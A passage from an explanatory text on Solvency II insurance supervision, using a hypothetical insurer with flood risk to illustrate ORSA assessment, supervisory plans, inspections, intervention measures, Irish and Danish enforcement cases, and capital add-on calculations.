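- **Valuation:** the accuracy of reported investments, the share that the insurer values by alternative methods, and the reasons for changes in technical provisions.
- **Capital management:** the solvency ratio, the volatility of the SCR, and the expected development of the SCR and own funds.

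The supervisor can follow these indicators over time or compare them with those of similar companies. It also considers outside influences, such as the state of the economy.

To score governance, the supervisor judges how the insurer performs its ORSA and how far managers use it in their decisions. This judgement draws on the minutes, board plans and other evidence that the supervisor gathered while questioning Insurer A. The supervisor uses the contents of the report, such as stress tests and projected own funds, to assess the risk profile and capital management. An insurer whose excellent ORSA reveals an alarming flood risk should therefore score well for governance and badly for its risk profile.

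### The business model analysis

An insurer with a good solvency ratio today can still have a business model that will gradually ruin it. The revised guidelines therefore add a business model analysis, in which the supervisor works out how the insurer makes money and whether it can continue to do so. EIOPA's draft defines a business as viable if it can earn adequate returns in the short term, and sustainable if it can do so over a longer period. Supervisors would carry out the analysis at least every three years and after major changes, such as a large acquisition.

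The supervisor studies the insurer's market and the wider economy, then the current business, and then the strategy and business plan, looking for risks at each step. It then judges whether the business is viable and sustainable, and what could make it fail. Some supervisors do this analysis as part of the risk rating, while others do it separately and use the results in the rating.

The ORSA helps supervisors mainly with the qualitative part of their analysis, such as the company's appetite for risk and what its success depends on. EIOPA lists it as a source for this part, alongside the annual report and internal strategy papers. The supervisor compares what these documents show with the accounts and quantitative templates. If they do not match, the company may not be carrying out its strategy.

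Insurer A's documents do not match, because the company has not grown as last year's ORSA projected. Perhaps competitors undercut it, or managers turned business away. The supervisor should also ask where the growth was supposed to come from. If Insurer A can win new customers only along the river, where other insurers are reluctant to sell, growth would increase its flood risk.

EIOPA reminds supervisors that financial projections are the insurer's own view of its future, and that supervisors' analysis must not undermine the board's responsibility for running the company. This is hard to follow in practice, because a supervisor that thinks a growth plan is unrealistic has to say so, even though the managers probably know their market better.

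### Scores and judgement

Suppose Insurer A could have sent either a poor report or a better one this year, with the same homes, reinsurance and own funds in both cases. The supervisor has just read the poor one and questioned the company about it. Nobody can explain the €26 million for flood risk, and the directors had not noticed that a flood would take the ratio below their own floor.

The candid report has the worse figures. It explains the €26 million and puts back the €10 million for the claims system, which raises overall solvency needs to €236 million. It also adds a scenario in which a flood and a fall in investments reduce the ratio to 98%, and includes the board's plan for getting back to 130%.

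The supervisor might score the two versions like this, with 1 as the best score and 4 as the worst:

| | Candid ORSA | Poor ORSA |
|---|---|---|
| Business and performance | 2 | 2 |
| System of governance | 2 | 3 |
| Risk profile | 3 | 3 |
| Valuation | 2 | 2 |
| Capital management | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Risk class after judgement | 2 | 3 |

Rounding the averages would put both versions in class 2, but under EIOPA's draft a supervisor must not assign a risk class mechanically from thresholds and scores alone. A weak ORSA makes the other scores less reliable. The poor version's score of 2 for capital management depends partly on projections from a company that cannot explain its own flood figure, which is a good reason to put that version in class 3.

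The two risk profile scores are the same only because the supervisor compared Insurer A with its competitors, which add more for flood risk, instead of relying on the poor report. If the supervisor had accepted that report's account and given the risk profile a 2, both versions would have averaged 2.2, and Insurer A would have gained nothing by being candid.

Relying on judgement is risky because supervisors may go easy on managers they have known for years. If a supervisor overrides the calculated impact class, the draft requires the decision to go through internal governance and rest on objective evidence. It doesn't set these conditions for risk scores. Supervisors may override those "where appropriate", although they must still document their conclusions and treat insurers consistently. EIOPA should have applied the stricter conditions to both, because risk scores depend more on opinion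 than impact classes do.

### What the plan contains

Supervisors must give every insurer an impact class and a risk class, but can choose whether to combine them into one rating. Under EIOPA's 2015 guidelines, the supervisor bases its plan on these ratings, the particular risks it has found, and its own "priorities and constraints".

The number of available staff limits what a supervisory plan can include. The guidelines set no minimum number of supervisors per insurer, so two authorities could give the same company the same ratings but very different amounts of attention. EIOPA hopes that software for collecting and checking data will leave staff more time for difficult judgements.

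The plan sets the frequency and intensity of supervision for each insurer. For some insurers, the supervisor may decide that reading the regular reports is enough. For others, the plan can name the main areas of concern, the analysis that staff will do at their own offices, the type and timing of meetings, any inspection, the time for this work and the expected follow-up. One plan can also cover several insurers with similar risks, for example through a survey on one theme.

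EIOPA's draft revised guidelines require supervisors to set a minimum level of engagement for each insurer, taking into account its size, complexity and inherent riskiness. Supervisors must also carry out a complete supervisory review of every insurer at least every three years. The 2015 guidelines contain neither rule.

The three-year review would help with small insurers whose risk indicators never cross a trigger, a weakness of the Irish practice the IMF described. Supervisors can still decide how thorough a complete review of a small company needs to be, so an overstretched authority could meet the deadline by making its reviews shallower.

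The supervisor also uses the ratings to decide how often an insurer must send its regular supervisory report. The supervisor must tell the insurer at least three months before the end of the insurer's financial year, which usually means by the end of September, so an ORSA report that arrives in October is too late to change that year's decision. In 2014, respondents asked for five months' notice, but EIOPA thought this would be difficult because of when supervisors receive the year's reports.

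The supervisor can revise the rest of the plan at any time, for example if new information changes a rating or an analysis takes longer than expected. If staff find a serious weakness early, they can skip the remaining steps and take supervisory measures. EIOPA also expects them to consider how willing the insurer is to fix its problems and what it has done about them.

### Inspections

An inspection lets the supervisor check the records behind the insurer's reports. At Insurer A, inspectors could compare the addresses on a sample of policies with those in the flood model. They might find that the company has recorded hundreds of riverside homes at the address of the broker who sold the policies. Comparing the ORSA report with the quantitative templates would not reveal this error.

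The supervisor can carry out regular inspections under the plan or add one when a problem arises. EIOPA's guidelines divide an inspection into preparation, fieldwork and written conclusions. Inspectors may visit companies that do outsourced work for the insurer, so Insurer A's supervisor could look at the claims system whose failure no longer appears in the ORSA. The supervisor then sends its conclusions to the people who run the insurer and gives them a reasonable time to respond.

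If an insurer operates across borders, supervisors from several countries can inspect it together, with EIOPA where relevant. Under EIOPA's draft, a joint team can enter the insurer's premises, examine data in its computer systems and obtain explanations from the company. The supervisor in the insurer's home country writes the report and adopts the measures. If it disregards any of the team's joint conclusions, it must give the other participants its reasons. The other supervisors can use those conclusions only for measures within their own powers, so they may have to rely on the home supervisor to correct a serious problem they find.

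### Two plans for Insurer A

Insurer A's two ratings could lead to plans like these for the coming year:

| | After the candid ORSA | After the poor ORSA |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Impact 3, risk 2 | Impact 3, risk 3 |
| Off-site analysis | Check of the flood calculation | Full review of the flood data and a rerun of the scenario |
| Meetings | One with the head of risk and a director | Four with the head of risk and two with the board |
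| Inspection | None this year | Two weeks, covering policy records, the flood model and the claims system |
| Regular supervisory report | Every two years | Every year |
| Follow-up | Progress on the board's plan | Response to the inspection's conclusions |
| Staff time | 15 days | 75 days |

The supervisor still checks the flood calculation after the candid report, because the homes are no safer than before. It can do this quickly because it already has the calculation and the board's plan. After the poor report, the supervisor has to find out for itself what the company should have told it. It could have used the extra 60 days to supervise four insurers like the candid version of Insurer A for a year.

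These plans give Insurer A a practical reason to follow EIOPA's advice not to hide risks. The candid report includes a scenario in which the company's capital ends below the SCR, yet it leads to fewer meetings and no inspection. The company would notice the lighter supervision even if the supervisor never told it the rating.

Rewarding good reports with fewer inspections is risky, though. A company could hire consultants to write a thoughtful ORSA that its board never uses, and the supervisor would have fewer chances to find out. It makes sense to inspect some well-rated insurers anyway, and to choose at least a few at random. A complete review every three years would also help, if it involved more than reading the next report.

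### Ireland's approach

National supervisors have their own frameworks. In 2011, after the financial crisis, the Central Bank of Ireland introduced PRISM, the Probability Risk and Impact SysteM. Under PRISM, supervisors decided how much attention to give a firm based on how much damage its failure could do and how likely it was to fail, much as they do with EIOPA's two ratings.

The Central Bank of Ireland has since replaced PRISM with an approach that starts with whole sectors. In *Our Approach to Supervision* (2025), it reports that it is responsible for more than 13,000 entities, about 9,000 of them investment funds. It describes its resources as finite and does not try to prevent every failure. Each sector has a multi-year supervisory strategy, which the Central Bank updates annually. Since January 2025, a single directorate has supervised insurers' compliance with all their regulatory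 requirements, according to the Central Bank's *Transforming Regulation and Supervision*.

Firms that could do the most harm also have their own supervisory teams, which watch them continuously. To choose these firms, the Central Bank considers whether a disorderly failure would threaten financial stability, how much harm the firm could do to consumers and investors, and how exposed it is to financial crime. It also considers its past experience with the firm and its view of how well the firm can manage these risks. The teams hold a set amount of contact with key people each year and assess five kinds of risk:

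- business model and strategy
- culture, governance and risk management
- operational resilience
- financial resilience
- financial crime.

An insurer's ORSA presumably matters most when supervisors assess governance and financial resilience. The Irish list has no separate category for valuation, but it gives operational resilience and financial crime more prominence than EIOPA's five areas do.

In 2026, the Central Bank clarified that continuous supervision of a firm is in addition to the supervision of its sector. According to William Fry's *Central Bank Updates Supervisory Approach*, the bank has told, or will tell, the firms concerned. It has kept its impact ratings, but they are no longer the main factor in how intensively it supervises a firm.

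Supervising by sector suits risks that many insurers share. If Insurer A were Irish and did not have its own supervisory team, a review of flood risk across all home insurers could reveal that Insurer A adds less capital for that risk than its competitors. The review would be less likely to reveal that €10 million for the claims system had disappeared from one company's ORSA.

The three-year rule in EIOPA's draft could be demanding for a supervisor that works this way. EIOPA allows common plans for similar insurers, but a flood review of 30 companies would not be a complete review of any of them. The supervisor would still have to look at each company's governance, valuation and capital, without a dedicated team for the smaller insurers.

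## Correcting weak governance before capital is raised

The inspectors spend two weeks at Insurer A and find four problems. The company has recorded about 600 riverside homes at the addresses of the brokers who sold the policies, so its flood model places them on safer ground. Nobody in the risk management team is responsible for the €26 million that the ORSA adds for flood risk, so nobody could justify it. The €10 million for a failure of the claims system disappeared when the employee who had estimated it left. The directors read a summary of the ORSA that omitted their own 130% floor, so they were unlikely to notice that a flood would take the ratio below it, to 118%.

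Despite these problems, Insurer A's solvency ratio is still 145%, so it is not close to breaching its capital requirement. A supervisor that could enforce only capital rules would have to wait for a breach, but under Solvency II the supervisor can order the company to fix the problems now.

### From a finding to an order

EIOPA expects the supervisor to judge how significant each weakness is before choosing a measure, but gives no formula for doing so. Potential deficiencies count as well as actual ones, so the supervisor can object to Insurer A's dependence on one employee's memory before it causes a loss. The wrong addresses may have distorted the flood figure by millions, but a few clerks can correct them in weeks. The directors' summary is arguably the more serious problem, even though it didn't distort any figures, because directors who cannot see their own limit will miss a breach from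 any cause.

Insurer A can then respond to the inspectors' written conclusions. It accepts that the addresses are wrong, but it objects to paying for an outside review of the flood model and argues that the board meant the 130% floor for normal years, not for the months after a disaster. The supervisor accepts the argument about the floor, provided that the board writes down how long a breach may last and how the company would recover. It insists on the outside review because the team that would otherwise check the model overlooked the wrong addresses.

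The supervisor's written orders to Insurer A might look like this:

| Problem | What Insurer A must do | Deadline | How the supervisor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong addresses | Correct the policy records | 2 months | A new sample of policies |
| Nobody responsible for the flood figure | Appoint someone and commission an outside review of the model | 4 months | The reviewer's report and an interview |
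| Missing claims-system risk | Assess a complete failure of the provider | 4 months | The analysis itself |
| Incomplete summary for directors | Compare every scenario with the floor and adopt a plan for breaches | Next board meeting | Board papers and minutes |
| Unreliable ORSA | Carry out a new one | 6 months | The new ORSA report |

The new ORSA comes last because, if Insurer A repeated the assessment next week, the same people would put the same addresses into the same model.

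EIOPA also wants supervisors to have an internal process that keeps their measures consistent, proportionate, objective and well documented. Without one, two insurers with the same fault could get very different orders, depending on which staff member read the file. The supervisor then monitors the repairs and adjusts its plan. If Insurer A corrects its records on time, the supervisor may not need some of the meetings planned for next year.

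### The ladder of intervention

EIOPA's draft revised guidelines tell supervisors to apply measures according to a "ladder of intervention", so that their response grows with the seriousness of the problem. The draft has no complete list of rungs, but supervisors' options run roughly in this order:

- more intensive discussions with the insurer, and more frequent reporting
- orders to repair specific weaknesses, which can include a remediation plan, changes to risk management or key functions, and an outside review
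- a new ORSA outside the normal cycle
- limits on dividends, or the replacement of board members
- a capital add-on
- withdrawal of the insurer's licence.

A supervisor must consider a capital add-on when other measures have not dealt with the governance deficiencies, but it can also impose one earlier. EIOPA treats withdrawing an insurer's licence as the ultimate measure because withdrawal is irreversible and affects policyholders.

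In the draft's example, an insurer's risks differ from the assumptions of the standard formula. The supervisor could first ask the insurer to replace some of the formula's parameters with ones based on its own data. If those are unsuitable, it could require an internal model and, if that fails too, consider an add-on. The first step would not help Insurer A much, because the Delegated Regulation, as originally adopted, lets insurers replace parameters for ordinary premium and reserve risk but not for natural catastrophes. An internal model of flood risk could take years to build and approve.

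EIOPA admits that the next step is not always easy to identify. The European actuaries' association AAE (2021) had asked for the ladder to be defined more clearly, in a way that balanced supervisors' agility against consistency between countries. The draft mostly leaves that balance to supervisors. This is probably right, since a fixed sequence would force them to try measures they expect to fail, but it makes it hard for insurers to predict what will follow a first order.

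The orders that Denmark's financial supervisor, Finanstilsynet, gave DSV Insurance, the insurer of the logistics group DSV, after an inspection in June 2025 are an example of the milder measures supervisors can take. According to Finanstilsynet's *Redegørelse om inspektion i DSV Insurance A/S*, the board's ORSA for 2024 did not meet the requirement to assess all material risks, including IT security, compliance and climate risks. DSV Insurance (2026) accepted the orders and had already strengthened its processes before the inspection report arrived. It replied that many of the orders concerned updating and formalising documentation, and that the faults had not materially affected the quality of its insurance operations. The company may be right, but the supervisor cannot confirm this from an ORSA that leaves out IT security.

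In another inspection, Finanstilsynet found that an insurer's board had not considered whether the company's elevated operational risk, including IT risk, exceeded the level assumed in the standard formula. Finanstilsynet ordered the company to give the difference enough attention. Insurer A made a similar mistake with flood risk, analysing its deviation from the formula only qualitatively.

Finanstilsynet routinely issues orders like these. Its *Tilsynsindsatser 2025* reports 501 orders and 25 reprimands in 2025, though these totals are not limited to insurers. The supervisor completed 155 inspections that year, 88% of them within its eight-month target. Eight months is a long time to leave a serious weakness in place, so an insurer should start fixing it when the inspectors first point it out.

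Supervisors can also impose a capital add-on and order governance repairs at the same time. BaFin's *SIGNAL IDUNA Lebensversicherung a.G* (2023) reports that in May 2023 BaFin imposed an add-on on a life insurer and ordered it to fix weaknesses in IT governance found during an inspection. The orders became final that November. Another BaFin notice describes the same combination, with a deadline for the repairs.

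### Powers and expectations

Supervisors get their powers from the Directive and national law, and EIOPA's guidelines set out how to use them. Article 34 of the Directive is the broadest source of these powers. It requires member states to let supervisors take preventive and corrective measures, and any necessary measures towards an insurer or its board members. Supervisors must use these powers in a timely and proportionate way.

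Some of the more specific powers are new. From January 2027, under Directive (EU) 2025/1, certain insurers must prepare pre-emptive recovery plans, which set out in good times what they would do in bad ones. They must update these plans at least every two years. The table compares the law with what EIOPA's draft adds to it:

| Measure | What the law provides | What EIOPA adds |
|---|---|---|
| Order to fix a weakness | Supervisors have this power under Article 36 | Written notice, a deadline where appropriate, and monitoring |
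| Warning of a capital shortfall | Article 138 obliges the insurer to report any risk of breaching its SCR in the next three months | Supervisors should also watch their own indicators |
| New ORSA | Article 45 obliges the insurer to carry one out after a significant change in its risk profile | Supervisors can request one when the SCR is at risk |
| Recovery measures | From 2027, Article 136a lets supervisors require an insurer in deteriorating health to carry out its pre-emptive plan | Supervisors should check that the plan fits the insurer's governance |
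| Limits on dividends | From 2027, Article 144b allows them in exceptional liquidity trouble | A last resort |
| Replacement of board members | Article 34 allows necessary measures towards board members | A last resort |
| Action when the ratio falls below the insurer's own floor | No specific rule | Possible early intervention |

Insurer A would be legally obliged to correct its flood records once the supervisor ordered it to. The supervisor would have a much weaker case for stopping the insurer's dividend, because the company has plenty of capital and can easily pay its bills.

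### Early intervention near the SCR

An insurer that breaches its SCR has to produce a recovery plan, but by then it may have few options. EIOPA therefore added early intervention to the revised guidelines, for cases where an insurer's solvency has started to deteriorate and will probably fall below the SCR if nobody acts. The draft describes early intervention as closer supervision, which should be kept separate from a capital add-on.

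An insurer must warn the supervisor itself if it sees a risk of a breach within three months, but it can only report what it notices. EIOPA therefore expects supervisors to develop their own indicators. The draft suggests four quantitative ones:

- a solvency ratio at or below a threshold that the supervisor has set
- a significant drop in the ratio
- a significant increase in volatility
- a ratio below the insurer's own risk appetite threshold, such as Insurer A's 130%.

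The supervisor can combine these quantitative triggers with qualitative signs, including concerns about the board, critical remarks from the auditors of the solvency balance sheet, falling profits, a major operational failure or financial trouble at the main shareholders. It can also look at how soon bonds that count towards own funds will mature. The qualitative signs are valuable because a badly run insurer may miscalculate its ratio, and then none of the quantitative triggers would work.

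A trigger starts an assessment but does not automatically lead to measures. If the supervisor decides to act, it would normally begin with more discussions, extra reporting or a request for a new ORSA. Only in extreme situations would it restrict dividends, replace board members or, under Article 144b, temporarily stop life insurance customers from cashing in their policies.

An insurer must repeat its ORSA when its risk profile has changed enough to require a new one, but the company makes the first judgement about whether that has happened. Managers who are slow to admit that their business has deteriorated will also be slow to start a new ORSA. The power to request one lets the supervisor act without waiting for them, and if they refuse, the supervisor can use its general powers under Article 34.

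Few insurers stay below their SCR for long. EIOPA's *Supervisory statement on supervisory practices and expectations* (2021) counted 12 that breached it for two consecutive years between 2016 and 2019, less than 0.5% of the insurers under Solvency II. Early intervention will therefore mostly affect companies that still comply with the law, and they can fairly ask why they should face extra demands. With a company like Insurer A, the supervisor can justify those demands largely by pointing to the limit the company set for itself.

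### The insurer's own floor as a benchmark

EIOPA's draft expects each insurer to set its own capital buffer, large enough to keep normal swings in its solvency ratio from breaching the SCR. The insurer should base the buffer on its knowledge of its own business, and the supervisor can challenge it.

Insurer A's floor of 130% means own funds of €260 million, €60 million more than its SCR. Suppose a bad year for storms cuts its own funds from €290 million to €250 million. The ratio would fall to 125%, which is legal but below the floor. The supervisor could then ask the board to explain the fall and how it plans to get back to 130%.

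Suppose a competitor has the same finances but a floor of 110%. With own funds of €250 million, the competitor would be €30 million above its floor, while Insurer A would be €10 million below its floor. Insurer A's board, though more cautious, would face the questions first, so it might be tempted to lower its floor.

Supervisors can limit this temptation by using more than one trigger. A fixed threshold applies to every company whatever its board decides, and a fall of 20 percentage points in a year is worth investigating at either insurer. AAE reported that some national supervisors already used specific thresholds to respond to low ratios before any breach, while others looked at the company's risk appetite or stress tests.

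The supervisor can probably best check the floor against the insurer's own ORSA. Insurer A estimates that a severe flood would cost it €54 million. If it started at its floor of 130%, it would end the year with own funds of €206 million and a ratio of 103%, just above the requirement. If it started at 110%, it would end at 83%. A floor of about 127% would be just enough to meet the requirement after the flood. If the board proposed to lower the floor to 110%, the supervisor could ask why it wanted a buffer too small to cover the loss in its own scenario. This check works only if the flood estimate is sound, which is another reason to correct the addresses first.

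### Two Irish settlements

Supervisors usually correct governance in private, so outsiders see a small and unrepresentative share of the cases. BaFin publishes only certain measures and fines against insurers, some of them anonymously (*Publication of measures*, 2016). The Central Bank of Ireland has published two settlements in unusual detail. Both concern risk management and internal controls more than the ORSA, but an ORSA depends on those controls to supply its data and to get the board's attention.

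The Central Bank of Ireland's *Enforcement Action* (2018) describes the first case, which involved PartnerRe Ireland Insurance and a sister company, Partner Reinsurance Europe. Both had used certain reinsurance arrangements to reduce their SCRs by more than the rules allowed. An actuarial firm had warned them in 2014 that the Central Bank might not accept this, and their auditors raised the same problem from August 2016. Both advisers told them to ask the Central Bank, but the companies filed their 2016 quarterly returns without doing so. Neither their boards nor their risk committees received the warnings.

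PartnerRe Ireland overstated its solvency ratio in every quarter of 2016, by an average of 93 percentage points. Its true ratio was below 100% from the second quarter, but the company did not tell the Central Bank of a potential breach until March 2017. An indicator based on the reported ratio would not have shown the problem for most of a year. A supervisor who had seen the auditors' concerns could have found it much sooner.

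The company had also exceeded one of its own limits. Its exposure to wind damage on the south-east coast of the United States was $17.3 million, $2.3 million more than its risk appetite allowed. The board heard about this in March 2017 and raised the limit by the same amount. Poor information had led the directors to think that the breach was immaterial, and they did not learn until April that it was serious enough to report to the Central Bank. Under Irish governance rules, a company's own limit can therefore have legal consequences even though Solvency II does not set it. The Central Bank criticised the controls and the late, inadequate information. It did not say that a board may never raise a limit, but a limit does little to restrain risk-taking if it is raised to match the exposure.

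The Central Bank had the companies fix their problems before it fined them. It raised its ratings of their governance risk and operational risk and, in June 2017, gave each a list of required improvements, called a Risk Mitigation Programme. The companies hired an outside consultant to review their governance and Solvency II processes, and resubmitted their 2016 returns. The Central Bank opened its investigation in September 2017. By the end of May 2018 it was satisfied with the improvements, and in August it fined the two companies a total of €1.54 million in its first enforcement action over Solvency II.

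The second settlement shows how long a partial repair can go unnoticed. AXA Life Europe, an Irish insurer, sold savings policies in Germany with a guarantee from its French parent. In 2006, BaFin warned the insurer's German branch that some policy documents overstated the guarantee, which could end automatically under certain conditions. The company removed the overstated references from policies it issued from 2008, but did nothing to identify the affected policies it had already sold.

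According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Enforcement Action* (2022), the problem resurfaced when the Central Bank assessed a proposed sale of the company. In February 2019, the insurer submitted information indicating that its documents had made the conditions clear. The Central Bank asked for a sample of the 2006 policies and found that some had not made them clear. An independent review then found about 25,500 policies that mentioned the guarantee without its conditions. The Central Bank called the company's 13-year failure to manage the resulting risks "reckless". It also found that the board had not properly assessed possible conflicts of interest when it discussed the guarantee in 2018. It fined the company €3.64 million, after a 30% discount for settling early.

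In this case, reading a few original documents achieved more than relying on the company's own account of them. When Insurer A reports that it has corrected its addresses, its supervisor should read the original documents for a new sample of policies, including old ones.

Insurer A passes that check. The outside reviewer finds that the flood model had also left out a reinsurance contract, which made the company look riskier and roughly cancelled out the effect of the wrong addresses. The new ORSA therefore gives the same figures as before, a flood loss of €54 million and an extra need of €26 million. Someone can now explain those figures, the assessment covers the claims system, and the directors have a plan for a ratio below 130%. The company's earlier flood figures were right by luck, and the orders gave it a method that should still work next year. The orders did not change the standard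 formula, which still understates the company's flood risk by €26 million.

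## Capital add-ons: legal grounds and calculation

In its ORSA, Insurer A estimates its overall solvency needs at €226 million, €26 million more than its SCR. The supervisor cannot simply order the company to hold the higher amount. Under Article 45 of the Directive, the ORSA "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement" (*Own risk and solvency assessment*, EIOPA's online rulebook). The SCR can change only under a few other articles, and all of them except Article 37 concern insurance groups. Article 37 lets the supervisor set a capital add-on, an extra amount that becomes part of the insurer's SCR.

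This separation gives insurers some reason to be honest. If every euro of capital need identified in the ORSA raised the legal requirement by a euro, Insurer A would have an incentive to find fewer risks. But the separation is incomplete, because Article 45 requires the insurer to assess how significantly its risk profile deviates from the assumptions behind its SCR, and a significant deviation is also one of the main reasons for an add-on. The ORSA can therefore start the supervisor's inquiry, but the supervisor must then make its own calculation and meet conditions unrelated to the ORSA.

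Insurers worried about this before the rules took effect. *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Within the Solvency II Framework*, a policy letter from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, proposed that EIOPA describe a "standard insurer" to ease their fear of the ORSA. The description would translate the formula's assumptions into observable characteristics. Insurer A could then see, for instance, how many homes along one river the formula assumes, and would find it harder to call its own deviation insignificant.

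### The four grounds

Article 37, in EIOPA's *Capital add-on*, allows an add-on in four cases:

| Ground | What the supervisor has to conclude | Further condition | Size of the add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Standard formula | The insurer's risk profile deviates significantly from the formula's assumptions | Requiring an internal model is inappropriate or has not worked, or the insurer is still developing one | Enough to restore the one-in-200 standard |
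| (b) Internal model | The risk profile deviates significantly from the model's assumptions, because the model captures certain quantifiable risks insufficiently | The insurer has failed to adapt the model within an appropriate time | Enough to restore the one-in-200 standard |
| (c) Governance | Governance deviates significantly from the legal standards, and this prevents the insurer from properly identifying, measuring and managing its risks | Other measures are unlikely to improve matters enough within an appropriate time | Proportionate to the material risks that the deficiencies cause |
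| (d) Special valuation rules | The risk profile deviates significantly from the assumptions behind certain adjustments or transitional measures | If the supervisor approved their use, the deviation is temporary and does not justify withdrawing approval | Proportionate to the material risks that the deviation causes |

Under grounds (b) and (c), the supervisor can wait only an "appropriate" time for other remedies to work. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014) requires it to base that time on how likely and how severe the harm to policyholders would be, with a maximum of six months. Ground (a) has no such limit, but a limit matters less there because the supervisor can set an add-on while the insurer is still building its model.

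Ground (d) matters mostly to life insurers. Some are allowed to value long-term liabilities with special discount rates or to phase in the Solvency II valuation rules, and both can make their liabilities look smaller. An unsuitable adjustment therefore distorts own funds as well as the SCR, and the add-on has to correct for both. Suppose a life insurer has own funds of €500 million and an SCR of €300 million, but with an adjustment that suited its business, own funds would be €480 million and the SCR €310 million. The add-on is €30 million, the €20 million fall in own funds plus the €10 million rise in the SCR. It reduces the insurer's surplus over its requirement from €200 million to €170 million, the same as with a suitable adjustment.

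### "Exceptional circumstances"

The supervisor may use any of these grounds only "in exceptional circumstances". Under Recital 27 of the Directive, as quoted in William Fry's *EIOPA Publishes First Report on the Use of Capital Add-ons* (2018), an add-on is exceptional in the sense that it is a last resort, for when other measures are "ineffective or inappropriate". The test therefore depends on what else the supervisor could do, and the insurer's problem need not be rare. If ten home insurers had the same uncorrectable flood risk, the supervisor could in principle set an add-on for each.

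In its report on add-ons in 2018, EIOPA similarly said that supervisors should consider an add-on only when other measures have failed, are unlikely to succeed or are not feasible. Supervisors therefore do not have to try every alternative first. This matters under ground (a), where an internal model may be unfinished or out of proportion to the problem. If a supervisor waited for another measure to fail, policyholders would have less protection in the meantime than the law requires. Yet in its report on 2017, EIOPA suspected that warnings that add-ons are exceptional and a last resort deterred supervisors from using them even when they thought one was needed.

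### The modified SCR

For grounds (a) and (b), the European Commission prescribes a subtraction:

add-on = modified SCR − current SCR

The modified SCR is what the formula or model would produce if it reflected the insurer's actual risks and met the one-in-200 standard. Both figures exclude any other add-on, whether set earlier or at the same time, so that the supervisor does not count the same problem twice.

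The supervisor starts by changing the assumptions and parameters that do not fit the insurer. If that is not enough, it can use another method, as long as that method is statistically sound and uses accurate and complete data. It may compare the insurer's SCR with those of companies with similar risks only if such methods are insufficient or inappropriate. Insurer A's competitors each add about 20% of their SCR for flood risk, but the supervisor could not set an add-on of €40 million on that basis while it has usable data about the homes Insurer A covers. In a 2009 consultation by CEIOPS, EIOPA's predecessor, the CRO Forum argued that an SCR below those of comparable companies should not be sufficient proof that an insurer needs an add-on (CEIOPS, *Summary of Comments on Consultation Paper 57*, 2009).

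Insurer A's supervisor now has corrected addresses and an outside review of the flood model, and replaces the formula's flood assumptions with ones that fit the riverside homes. This raises the underwriting module from €120 million to €149 million. The market module stays at €110 million, so the combined figure is the square root of 149² + 110² + 2 × 0.25 × 149 × 110, or about €206 million. Adding €18 million for operational risk gives a modified SCR of €224 million. The underwriting module rises by €29 million but the SCR by only €24 million, because the two modules are only partly correlated.

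### The 10% and 15% thresholds

The supervisor must then decide whether the deviation is significant. Under the Delegated Regulation, it considers the nature, type and size of the deviation, the likelihood and severity of harm to policyholders, how sensitive the relevant assumptions are, and how long the deviation will last and how much it will vary. If the modified SCR exceeds the current one by 10% or more, the supervisor must conclude that the deviation is significant unless those factors provide strong evidence to the contrary. At 15% or more, it must reach that conclusion whatever the evidence.

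For Insurer A, the thresholds are €220 million and €230 million. The excess is €24 million, or 12%, so the supervisor has to conclude that the deviation is significant unless there is strong evidence that it is not. A signed reinsurance contract that will halve the flood risk from next month might be such evidence, because it means the deviation will be short, but the directors' belief that the river is unlikely to flood would not be.

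Suppose the supervisor had instead found that a flood on the river would also hit a second town, which Insurer A's model had treated as a separate risk. The underwriting module might then be €158 million and the modified SCR €232 million. The excess would be 16%, and the reinsurance contract could not change the finding.

| | Now | Modified SCR of €224m | Modified SCR of €232m |
|---|---|---|---|
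| Underwriting module | €120m | €149m | €158m |
| Excess over the current SCR | – | 12% | 16% |
| Is the deviation significant? | – | Yes, unless strong evidence shows otherwise | Yes |
| Possible add-on | – | €24m | €32m |
| Solvency ratio with own funds of €290m | 145% | 129% | 125% |
| Ratio after the €54m flood | 118% | 105% | 102% |

Insurer A would not have to raise new money in either case. The add-on would turn €24 million or €32 million of its spare own funds into capital it must hold. But both ratios are below the board's floor of 130%, so the directors would have to use their new plan for breaches even though no flood had happened.

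In 2009, CEIOPS thought only supervisors' guidance could define "significant" more precisely, but the Commission put the percentages into binding law instead. This makes supervisors' findings more consistent, but they are less precise than the percentages make them look. The modified SCR of €224 million is only €4 million above the lower threshold, and a different but reasonable estimate of how high the river could rise might change it by more than that.

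### Why the ORSA figure is not enough

The company's own estimate of €226 million would have led to the same finding, since it exceeds the SCR of €200 million by 13%. But even without the prohibition in Article 45, the supervisor could not subtract the SCR from that estimate and set an add-on of €26 million.

The two figures can measure different things because an insurer may choose its own time horizon, level of safety and valuation methods in its ORSA. Suppose Insurer A's board is cautious and wants enough capital for a one-in-250-year flood. An add-on under ground (a) has to restore the one-in-200 standard, and the extra €2 million would go beyond it. If another insurer planned for a one-in-100-year flood, an add-on based on its ORSA would be too small.

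The €2 million difference is minor, and the supervisor could probably have guessed the right answer from the ORSA. The principle matters more, because using the €226 million would have penalised Insurer A for choosing a stricter standard than its competitors, and the board could then lower the add-on in next year's report by choosing a weaker one.

### From a deviation to a decision

Even a 16% deviation does not by itself permit an add-on. The supervisor must also satisfy the second half of ground (a) by addressing the possibility of an internal model, and must be able to explain why other measures would be inadequate.

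Under the Delegated Regulation, a requirement to use an internal model is ineffective if the insurer has not developed one or its model does not meet the conditions for approval. The requirement is inappropriate if, among other cases, the resources needed to develop the model are disproportionate to the size of the deviation. Suppose a partial model for flood risk would cost Insurer A €8 million to build. The regulation does not explain how to compare that expense with €24 million of capital, which the insurer already has and would keep. The supervisor decides that €8 million is too much for a deviation that one recalculation can correct, so the condition is met.

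This argument would be weaker if the deviation were €32 million. The larger the deviation, the more certain it is that the supervisor must call it significant, but the easier it also is to justify an expensive model. The supervisor might then order Insurer A to build the model and impose the add-on while it does so, which ground (a) also allows.

Because an add-on is a last resort, the supervisor must also consider measures outside ground (a). If Insurer A could buy enough reinsurance at a reasonable price, its risk would be closer to what the formula assumes, and an add-on might be unnecessary. If brokers' quotes show that it cannot, the supervisor may set the add-on, but Article 37 does not require it to.

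### The insurer's reply

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2012* (2015), the supervisor must tell the insurer that it intends to set an add-on, give its reasons and set a deadline for a response. It must consider any response before deciding. The regulation also lets the supervisor require the insurer to calculate the add-on, following the supervisor's specifications.

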